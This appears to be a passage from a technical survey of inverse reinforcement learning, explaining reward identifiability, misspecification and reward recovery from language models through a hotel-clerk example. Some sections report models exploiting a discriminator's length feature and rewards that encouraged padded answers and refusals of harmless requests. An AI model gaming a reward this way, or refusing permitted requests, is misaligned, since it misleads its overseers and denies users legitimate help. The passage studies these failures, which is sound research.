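Refitting works because it adds the model's new answers to the discriminator's training data as examples of the system's work. Once the model writes very long answers, length no longer distinguishes the expert's answers. In the hotel case, an agent that ended every confirmation with "Kind regards" would use the phrase more often than the clerk does. A refitted discriminator would then penalise the phrase until the agent's rate fell back to the clerk's 90%.

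Wiliński and colleagues also tried removing length from the features. Without it, the win rate after SFT was 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with a refitted one, so refitting made little difference. Removing the feature worked about as well as refitting, but a developer has to know which feature to remove. This is easier with eight named features than with a discriminator that takes raw text as input. Wiliński and colleagues report that VARL, the method that combines a discriminator with a verifier, had a similar problem. Its discriminators exploited length when they were given whole stories, and training was more stable when they were given summarised features.

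Refitting can't help with a property that the features leave out, such as whether a date is correct, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the system behaves like the expert. In the successful run after SFT, the AUC stayed near 0.5 even as the distance between the model's lengths and the expert's grew from 0.015 to 0.075 on the researchers' scale.

Refitting also doesn't correct errors that the expert and the agent share. Suppose both the clerk and the agent enter the wrong arrival date for guests who arrive after midnight. Wrong dates are equally common in both sets of confirmations, so the agent earns no reward for avoiding them. If the agent started getting these dates right, a discriminator that could detect the change would treat the correct dates as a sign that the clerk had not written the confirmation, and penalise the agent for them.

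The features themselves can also be wrong. Two of PARED's eight features are scores from another language model, and training may produce answers that that model overrates. Wiliński and colleagues claim only that refitting stopped the exploitation they observed, and say the usual risk of over-optimisation remains.

### Fitting the demonstrations and doing the task

A reward can explain every demonstration and still be wrong for the task. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) distinguishes a reward's fit to the demonstrations (data alignment) from its fit to the task (task alignment). The paper defines a task by dividing policies into acceptable ones, which don't have to be optimal, and unacceptable ones. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

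The reward that best fits the data may fail this test. Zhou and Li prove that a few demonstrations, even representative ones, can with high probability lead to a reward whose best policy does badly by the expert's own standard. The same can happen when the system works in an environment that behaves differently from the expert's.

Suppose that in every recording the hotel clerk asks one question, the customer approves, and the clerk books. A reward for approved bookings explains this behavior. A reward for asking questions, which gives 0.8 for the first question and approaches 1 as the clerk asks more, explains it almost as well. If an algorithm learns the second reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep asking questions and never book.

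Zhou and Li's remedy, called PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), avoids settling on one reward. It keeps every candidate reward under which the expert does nearly as well as the best possible policy. For each candidate, a policy's regret is the difference between its return and the best return available. PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

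minimise over π: max over r of [max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π)],

where U_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, and π′ is any competing policy. In the example, this gives:

| Policy | Return for approved bookings | Return for questions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, then book | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Keep asking, never book | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Book at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |

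PAGAR would choose the policy that asks once and then books, without determining which reward is right. In larger problems it can't list every policy, so it trains a second policy to do as well as possible under the current reward. It then searches for a reward that widens the performance gap between the two policies, and trains the first policy to close that gap.

The guarantee requires that at least one candidate reward be aligned with the task and that some policy do reasonably well under all the candidates. The designers also have to decide how far the expert may fall short of the best policy. If they allow too little, they end up with a single reward again, and if they allow too much, no policy will do well under every candidate.

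Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in small mazes where the true reward was known and the agent could see only the area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR needed fewer trials than GAIL to learn good policies, and with a single demonstration it still learned faster than the method it was built on. It also did better than existing methods when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent had to learn in mazes with different layouts. In simulated robot control, it mostly either matched existing methods with less training or did modestly better.

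Zhou and Li expect their conditions to hold more easily for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching the end of a maze. Booking the right room is similar, but how much the process bothers the customer is a matter of degree. The experiments included no dialogue.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can compare an inferred reward with the true one when the expert is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, because the true reward is a program they can run. They cannot do this when the expert is a clerk. Several groups have used language models trained this way as experts and tried to recover the reward from their behaviour.

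Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model. To measure how well the new reward recovered the toxicity reward, they used it to sort labelled sentences into toxic and non-toxic. It was right 84.2% of the time for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for the 410-million-parameter model.

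These figures measure agreement with the labels, not with the original reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, so they can't have been exact copies of it. The pairs already contrasted non-toxic text with toxic text, so the method didn't have to discover that the goal concerned toxicity.

The researchers also retrained the models with the recovered rewards. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the smaller model's probability of a toxic response was 12.4% before any reinforcement learning, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The recovered reward did about as well as the original for both models, but the original had reduced the larger model's toxicity only slightly.

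When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was only about 50% accurate, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using reward recovery to diagnose faulty training. But an auditor who didn't know the true reward would have trouble telling whether the original training or the recovery had failed.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to track how uncertain the recovered reward was, updating its estimate over five batches of data. A model trained on the reward from the first batch drifted off topic, repeated itself and produced fragments such as "Edit.And....", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Training on the rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

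A reward for helpfulness was harder to recover. The recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's in 72.5% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Using a model with eight billion parameters instead of one billion raised this only to 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues also found that the reward's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. They present this as a way to flag texts on which the reward can't be trusted. But when a reward is a weighted sum of features, its uncertainty grows almost automatically with the size of the features. The uncertainty can flag unfamiliar text, but not familiar text that the reward scores wrongly.

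*Learning from Failures*, by Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), concentrates on pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method requires a larger difference in reward for these pairs. Patel and colleagues report that this recovers the true reward more faithfully than standard IRL, and that training on the result reduces toxicity nearly as much as training on the true reward. They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. But the true reward stays in that set only if the trained model's response was better in each of these pairs, and a model that samples its responses will sometimes write the worse one.

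In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest to recovering the reward a model was trained on. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward. Their method uses the earlier result that a trained policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. This formula determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from among four responses by the original model to the same prompt. The constant is the same for all five responses, so it cancels and they never have to compute it.

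The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. Models trained on the recovered rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with models trained on the true rewards. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and 50% would mean that it rated neither model better overall. Plain imitation of the trained model's responses reached 38.5%. DPO, which produces no separate reward, did slightly better than the recovered rewards, at 49.6%.

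These conditions are much more favourable than those a company would have with human experts. The researchers compared the same model before and after training, which largely removes the differences in style that worried Sun and van der Schaar. The formula describes how the expert was made. The researchers could also generate as many responses as they needed, and recovery was noticeably worse with 5,000 pairs than with 50,000. A hotel has no record of what its clerk would have written without any goal, and no formula for how the clerk's goals produced the confirmations.

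Recovering a reward accurately also reproduces its faults. Some of the rewards that Beigi and colleagues studied encouraged padded answers or refusals of harmless requests, and the recovered versions did too. The researchers used a recovered reward to correct such faults by splitting it into components and penalising those behind the bad behaviour. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 91% of harmful ones. Finding the faulty components required responses already labelled as exploiting the reward, about 100 to 500 by the researchers' estimate. They could not identify these components from the recovered reward alone, because padding raised it just as real improvements did.

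## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even with more recordings of a human expert, we may not be able to tell what the expert was pursuing. To find the most we could learn from behaviour, suppose the behavioural model is correct and the recordings are unlimited, so we know exactly how often the expert takes each action in each situation.

Consider two hotel clerks. As before, booking at once gets the customer the right room 90% of the time, and confirming first raises this to 97%. Suppose also that the extra turn carries no penalty for either clerk and that every customer who gets a wrong room complains. The first clerk cares about customers and values a right booking at 20, while the second fears complaints and values each complaint at −20.

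| | Value of CONFIRM | Value of BOOK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who cares | 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 | 0.90 × 20 = 18.0 | 1.4 |
| Clerk who fears complaints | 0.03 × −20 = −0.6 | 0.10 × −20 = −2.0 | 1.4 |

Under Boltzmann rationality at temperature 1, a difference of 1.4 makes both clerks confirm about 80% of the time, so even a million recordings of each would not be enough to tell them apart.

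### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

A reward ranks policies by their expected return. Skalse and Abate identify three changes to a reward that never alter this ranking.

The simplest way to change the rewards without changing the behaviour they explain is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Valuing a correct booking at 40 instead of 20 only changes the units if every other reward also doubles.

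Potential shaping moves reward between time steps. We choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the state "waiting for the customer's approval" has a potential of 5 and all other states have a potential of 0. The clerk then gains 5γ for asking and loses 5 when the customer answers. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. The potential of every later state cancels in the same way, so the return of a whole conversation changes only by the potential of its first state, which the clerk can't influence. But anyone who read the new reward step by step would conclude that the clerk enjoys asking and dislikes being answered. Shaping may partly explain why GDPL, the booking system that learned a reward for each turn, gave a negative reward to a turn that supplied the address a user had requested.

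The third change, redistribution over next states, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If 80% of customers approve when the clerk asks and 20% object, a reward of 1 for each approval and a reward of 4 for each objection both average 0.8 per question. A clerk who wants approvals would therefore ask as often as one who wants objections. Results that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

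The two clerks in the first example differ in this last way. Adding 20 per call to the fearful clerk's reward doesn't change that clerk's behaviour, because every call ends in exactly one booking. A right room is then worth 20 to both clerks, and a wrong room followed by a complaint is worth 0 to both. Their rewards differ only for a wrong room without a complaint, which no recording contains. That outcome is worth 0 to the clerk who cares and 20 to the fearful clerk.

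Adding a constant to every turn's reward can change the ranking, because it favours longer conversations. The ranking stays the same only if the process never ends, in which case adding the constant is a form of potential shaping.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these three changes (scaling, shaping and redistribution) turns one into the other. A policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards for each transition, weighted by how often the policy makes that transition. These weights are called the policy's occupancy measure. Switching policies can move the occupancy measure only in some directions. Shaping and redistribution change the reward only in directions in which the occupancy measure cannot move, so they don't affect the ranking. In the remaining directions, two rewards produce the same ranking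 only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a learned reward ranks policies differently from the true one, we need to know how bad the error is. The length of the difference between the two rewards is a poor measure of this. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure even if they rank policies identically, and arbitrarily close even if their rankings are opposite.

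They use the STARC distance (from "standardised reward comparison") instead, which takes three steps:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards.

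The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a clerk faces the same choice again and again, between CONFIRM, BOOK and transferring the customer to a colleague. Here the first step amounts to subtracting the average of the three rewards. If the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, three candidates compare with them as follows:

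| CONFIRM, BOOK, TRANSFER | Plain distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 0 | 32.4 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| −0.3, −0.2, 0 | 4.0 | 1 |

The first candidate is the true reward in different units, yet it is the farthest from the true reward by plain distance. The third candidate is much closer by that measure, even though it favours the opposite of everything the clerk wants.

The STARC distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose a developer replaces one policy with another that is at least as good under the learned reward. Then

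loss under the true reward ≤ U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × STARC distance,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Computing the distance requires the true reward, however, so a hotel couldn't use it to check what it had learned from its clerks. Its main use is in proving how large the error can be.

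### What different experts reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that could explain a maximum-causal-entropy expert, one who trades reward against keeping choices varied. Let λ be the weight on variety and π the expert's policy. For any function v that gives a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

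produces exactly the policy π, and v is then the expert's value function. There are no other solutions. The policy determines the first term, and v can be anything.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a reward consists of 10,000 numbers. The expert's policy provides only 9,000 independent numbers, because the 10 probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 unknowns, one value of v for each state.

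The terms in v are potential shaping, averaged over next states, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove the same for Boltzmann-rational experts. For both kinds of expert, unlimited recordings are enough to rank every policy correctly in the environment where the recordings were made.

A perfectly optimal expert reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes makes mistakes. In the three-way choice, an optimal clerk always confirms, whether the rewards for confirming, booking at once and transferring are 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 0 and 2. We learn that the clerk prefers confirming, but not whether a hasty booking is worse than a needless transfer. A Boltzmann-rational clerk with the first set of rewards books at once 26% of the time and transfers 4% of the time, and these figures are reversed with the second set. The clerk's mistakes are informative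 because worse mistakes are rarer, but this inference works only if the model describes the mistakes correctly.

Skalse and Abate show that an optimal expert's choices don't determine the ranking of policies unless there is just one state with two actions. They may not even determine which policies are optimal. If two actions are equally good and the clerk always picks the same one, the other will look worse than it is. A clerk who always confirms may have no preferences and be following a habit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no amount of observation can rule out that an optimal agent has no preferences, since a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal.

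Using several experts can narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known upper limit on how far each expert falls short of the best possible return. The method keeps every reward under which all the experts stay within their limits, so no expert has to be close to optimal. Adding an expert never enlarges this set, and it is certain to shrink the set if the new expert often takes actions the others never took and falls only slightly short of the best return. But the constant reward stays in this set too, so the method needs extra criteria to choose among the remaining rewards.

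### When the environment changes

The choice among rewards that fit the same behaviour starts to matter when conditions change. Suppose the hotel starts selling its rooms through a website that blocks all complaints. The clerk who cares still confirms 80% of the time. The clerk who feared complaints no longer risks any, so CONFIRM and BOOK are equally good and the clerk confirms half the time. An agent trained on the fearful clerk's reward would also become less careful once customers could no longer complain.

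The difference arises because redistribution depends on how likely each result is, and even a small change in these probabilities can matter. Suppose a reward gives 100 whenever a customer approves and −400 whenever one objects. If 80% approve, it adds nothing to the value of asking, so we could add it to the clerk's reward without changing behaviour. If 81% approve, it adds 81 − 76 = 5 points, far more than the 1.4 that separated CONFIRM from BOOK. If we had subtracted it instead, asking would now lose 5 points.

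Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for all three standard behavioural models. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, the set of rewards that fit the recordings equally well always contains pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1.

A change in the discount factor has the same effect, because the two parts of a shaping term no longer cancel. Suppose the clerk's discount factor is 0.99, and we add 99 points to the reward for asking and subtract 100 on the next turn. The clerk's behaviour doesn't change, since 0.99 × 100 = 99. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would count the later loss as only 90, and so would gain 9 points from asking.

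These are worst cases, and few people would believe that a clerk loses 400 points whenever a customer objects. Excluding such rewards in advance removes some of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate give the example of allowing only rewards that are non-zero for a single transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so their general argument about discount factors no longer applies. But excluding large rewards would not have separated the two clerks, because both of their motives are modest and plausible.

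A developer who can't narrow the set any further still has to choose a reward from it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) justifies one choice on the grounds that it minimises the average error when we know nothing else. It also notes earlier work showing that, for maximum-causal-entropy experts, the resulting reward can lead to errors in new environments.

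### Watching the expert in several environments

The hotel could learn more by watching one clerk under both sets of conditions. Suppose we don't know how much the clerk cares about right bookings, u, or about avoiding complaints, k. Where customers can complain, the clerk confirms 80% of the time, so

0.07 × (u + k) = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39, and u + k ≈ 19.8.

Where they can't, suppose the clerk confirms 65% of the time. Then

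0.07 × u = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62, and u ≈ 8.8.

Subtracting gives k ≈ 11.0, so the clerk had both motives, and fear was slightly stronger. A second branch where every wrong room also led to a complaint would not have helped, even if its clerks made mistakes at a different rate, because its recordings would again have determined only the sum of u and k.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover a maximum-causal-entropy expert's reward up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently. Two different discount factors also suffice. Their formula shows that each environment leaves its own shaping terms undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments do not differ sufficiently if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first and another in the second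 can produce the same new reward.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments in which an optimal expert acts. If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of environments reveals the reward as fully as behaviour can. Suppose the worst outcome is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and we want to know the value of a third. We offer the expert a choice between the third outcome and an equal chance of the best or the worst. The choice shows whether the third outcome's value is above or below one half. Each further offer can halve the range again, so ten offers narrow it to about a thousandth. When the experimenter has only a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

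Both theorems restrict what the reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues assume that it depends only on the state and action, and Amin and Singh assume that it depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies under all transition probabilities, so observing the expert in environments that differ only in those probabilities can't reveal the shaping. The shaping can change the ranking if the discount factor changes.

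The environments the expert works in also matter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows this with two small grid worlds that have the same reward features but different layouts. Teaching in the first gives a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a good choice of environments helps. They created sets of ten small random environments, some in which all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree and others in which the differences were uneven. They collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert and measured how far the learner fell short of the best possible policy in the worst of 1,000 new environments.

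| Method | Shortfall × 100, even differences | Shortfall × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learn a reward, using each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy behaviour in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, even though the expert followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. This undercuts a common argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a learned reward still works in new conditions where copied actions would not. Here the learned reward transferred better than the copied policy only when the expert had worked in several environments. Choosing those environments carefully made a large difference only when some were more dissimilar than others.

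In a second test, with 100 mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were useful because an expert who wanders evenly around one reveals that the reachable squares are all equally attractive. Similarly, the website without complaints is informative because it shows how the clerk behaves when one thing the clerk might care about is missing.

Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations can't remove all the error in a new environment. Some of the error comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and only a different set of environments can reduce that part. Their environments were small, and their rewards were weighted sums of known features. A hotel would also struggle to run this kind of experiment, because it can't suspend complaints to see how its clerks behave without them.

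Recordings from one workplace may not cover every situation that arises there. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents that have different rewards in the same environment. They assume that all the rewards are made up of a few shared components. An agent then need not visit every situation, as long as other agents visit the ones it misses.

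### Language models

For a language model that writes a single response, we can work out exactly what remains unknown. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the formula of Cao and colleagues needs no average over next states. A response also ends, so we can set γ to 1. With λ = 1, the reward for token a in text s is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − v(s′),

where π is now the expert's probability for the token and s′ is the text with that token added. To get the reward for a whole response y to a prompt x, we add up the rewards of its tokens. Each intermediate text contributes −v when the response reaches it and +v when the response moves on, so these terms cancel. Nothing follows the end of the response, so v is 0 there. The token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole response, which leaves

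R(x, y) = log π(y | x) + v(x).

The term v(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. So under the maximum-entropy model, the reward for a response is the log-probability that the expert would write it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the clerk has only three possible replies. The clerk begins with "All" 80% of the time, then writes "correct?" in 90% of these cases and "right?" in the other 10%. Otherwise the clerk writes "Booked". The table gives the token rewards for two choices of v. In the second, v is 5 for the text "All" and 0 for everything else.

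| Reply | Probability | Token rewards, v = 0 | Token rewards, v = 5 after "All" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct? | 72% | −0.22, −0.11 | −5.22, 4.89 | −0.33 |
| All right? | 8% | −0.22, −2.30 | −5.22, 2.70 | −2.53 |
| Booked | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

The token rewards depend heavily on v, so they can't show which word made a reply good. The totals don't depend on v, but they do depend on how often the clerk uses a particular wording. "All right?" asks for confirmation, which is the clerk's preferred action. It still scores lower than "Booked", the action the clerk usually avoids, because the clerk rarely phrases the question that way.

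A reward equal to the log-probability of each reply under the expert's policy captures only imitation. Maximising it together with the policy's own entropy reproduces the expert's policy, and maximising it alone gives a policy that always writes the expert's most likely reply. Supervised fine-tuning already estimates these log-probabilities.

One way to get more than imitation is to restrict the form of the reward. Suppose that it may depend only on whether a reply asks for confirmation. The two questions must then have the same reward, w, and we can set the reward for "Booked" to 0. Matching the clerk's 80% requires

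2eʷ / (2eʷ + 1) = 0.8, and so w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

"All right?" now scores as high as "All correct?", and both beat "Booked". An agent could use this reward to judge a question that the clerk never wrote. The improvement comes from the developer's assumption that wording doesn't matter, which the recordings didn't show. PARED's eight features are the same kind of restriction, so the choice of features partly determines whether the model can improve on its demonstrations.

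Observing the expert in a second environment is also harder to arrange for text, because the rule for adding a token never changes. A company could put new conditions in the prompt, for instance by stating that the customer can't complain, but an unrestricted reward can take different values for the changed prompt. Comparing the two conditions is therefore informative only if the developer assumes that the same reward applies to both.

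In a longer conversation, customers' replies bring back some of the uncertainty because the terms in v no longer cancel exactly. The formula subtracts the average of v over the possible replies, but the conversation continues from the reply the customer actually gave. The leftover terms average to zero for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is better. But they can change the score of an individual conversation, for example by raising the clerk's score when a customer happens to object. Cao and colleagues add that methods that set the policy proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward implicitly treat the expert as short-sighted. If applied to each reply separately, such a method would give a clerk's question a high reward in itself, even if the clerk asked only because the answer would prevent a mistake later.

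Restricting the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction, as Skalse and Abate stress. The hotel could assume that its clerks care only about right rooms and complaints, and then estimate how much each matters. If a clerk was also trying to meet an hourly quota, the calculation would still give two numbers, with the quota's effect hidden in them.

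## What goes wrong when the model of the expert is wrong

No behavioural model describes a real expert exactly. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Researchers can already detect differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models. Inverse reinforcement learning can still work if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward.

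A support worker at an online shop might have no refund button in their software and have to keep calls to a weekly average of six minutes. Recordings of these calls show neither constraint, so an algorithm that learns from them has to explain the worker's behaviour in some other way.

### When an error counts as harmless

Let f be the behavioural model the algorithm assumes, and g the one that describes the expert. An expert with true reward R* follows the policy g(R*), and the algorithm looks for a reward R that would produce the same policy under f, so that f(R) = g(R*).

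Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a model f of the expert robust to the expert's actual behaviour g if every reward R that f infers from g's policy ranks all policies as the true reward R* does. A weaker version requires only that R and R* have the same optimal policies. Both versions treat a reward that swaps two almost equal policies as no better than one that reverses the whole ranking. In 2024, Skalse and Abate therefore allowed a margin of error. They called f ε-robust to g if every such R lies within a STARC distance of ε from R*, where 0 means the same ranking and 1 the opposite one. The definition also requires that f stay within this margin when it is correct, be able to explain every policy that g can produce, and differ from g.

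Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy models tolerate an expert if, and only if, the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their real one. For example, they tolerate a support agent who slightly overrates politeness but otherwise chooses as the model assumes. When ε is small, a model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert generally tolerates no other model of the expert, because an optimal policy doesn't determine how the other policies rank.

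Assuming the wrong temperature is a common but harmless error when the expert has a single temperature, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a support agent who makes more mistakes late in the day has two temperatures. An algorithm that assumes one would infer that the agent cares less about the problems customers report in the evening.

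### Similar behaviour from opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate prove that a model of the expert can always predict nearly the right behaviour and still lead to a reward far from the true one. This is true of every continuous model, meaning one in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy. However small the error in the predicted policy, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be as close to 1 as we like.

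A choice between CONFIRM and BOOK shows why. Under Boltzmann rationality, a clerk who values confirming 0.01 more than booking at once confirms 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less confirms 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the STARC distance between their rewards is 1, but their confirmation rates differ by only half a percentage point. Even with a perfect model and 10,000 recorded calls, the standard error of the measured rate would also be half a percentage point.

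This example isn't alarming by itself, because a clerk who hardly cares loses very little if the algorithm gets the preference backwards. The STARC distance doesn't depend on the overall size of a reward, so it is as large for this mistake as for one about something the clerk cares about deeply. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem still holds if we consider only rewards of some fixed size. A reward can be large because it contains a lot of potential shaping, while the part that affects behaviour remains tiny. A minimum size would have to apply to what is left after removing the shaping.

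### A discount factor of 0.90 or 0.91

Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an algorithm will probably assume a somewhat wrong discount factor. Shaping terms then stop cancelling, as they do when the discount factor changes between environments. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a direct route and a detour to the same place.

Suppose a reward includes 90 points for entering the detour and a loss of 100 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two cancel:

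90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0.

With a discount factor of 0.91, they don't:

90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1.

In the hotel, confirming is the detour and booking at once is the direct route. Suppose the clerk's discount factor is 0.91, but the algorithm uses 0.90. The clerk confirms 80% of the time, so confirming is worth 1.39 more than booking at once. At 0.90, adding the 90 and the −100 to the reward changes nothing, so nothing in the recordings rules them out. At 0.91, they lower the advantage of confirming from 1.39 to 0.39, and an agent that follows the resulting reward confirms only 60% of the time. If the terms are 900 and −1,000, the advantage becomes −8.61, and the agent confirms about once in 5,500 calls.

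A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because larger terms can produce the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9001, terms of 9,000 and −10,000 again take away one point. According to the theorem, for any error in the discount factor and any threshold below 0.5, there is a true reward for which the algorithm may learn a reward farther from the true one than the threshold. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The theorem covers every behavioural model that ignores potential shaping, including all three standard ones, and every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

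The same holds for errors about the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that actions lead to particular results. As in the earlier example of approvals and objections, rewards that cancel out when 80% of customers approve can add several points when 81% do. The theorem again requires only an error in a single state, however small. It also applies when the algorithm knows the environment perfectly but the expert has false beliefs about it, because the expert's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

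### How far the worst cases reach

These theorems establish what an algorithm can't rule out, and an algorithm will not necessarily learn the worst reward available. Excluding implausible rewards in advance can help here too. Suppose that we allow only rewards of a simple form, in which confirming loses one point now and brings a benefit b on the next turn. The clerk's 80% then implies

0.91b − 1 = 1.39, and so b ≈ 2.62.

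An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 gets b ≈ 2.65, an error of about 1%, so the restriction has made the wrong discount factor almost harmless. As before, this works only if the true reward has the assumed form. Skalse and Abate also suggest that a developer who knows which rewards are likely could require the error to be small with high probability rather than in every case.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error in the model by the KL divergence between the expert's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Their main theorem is

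expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

We can check the bound in the hotel example. Let θ be the advantage of confirming, and suppose it lies between −3 and 3, which makes c about 0.04. If θ is really 1.39, the assumed model predicts that the clerk confirms 80% of the time. Suppose the clerk actually confirms 82% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.0013, so the theorem limits the error in θ to about 0.25. The algorithm infers θ = ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52, an error of 0.13.

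This doesn't contradict the negative theorems, because strong log-concavity excludes the cases on which they depend. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the policy, so the log-probabilities have no curvature in that direction. Hong and colleagues also explicitly assume that only one θ fits the data best. Their theorem therefore applies only after someone has found a family of rewards in which different rewards always produce different behaviour. Their error measure also has a weakness, because a small squared error can still reverse a weak preference.

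They also derive bounds for particular biases. For an expert whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the factors) / ((1 − first factor) × (1 − second factor)).

With two actions, rewards of up to 20, and factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is about 89. For comparison, the divergence between an 80–20 split and an even one is 0.19. The bound shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it is too loose for a hotel to estimate how large the error is.

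Hong and colleagues prove that with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, an expert can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause an error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. Their proof constructs an expert who is biased towards exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, and they consider such an expert unlikely.

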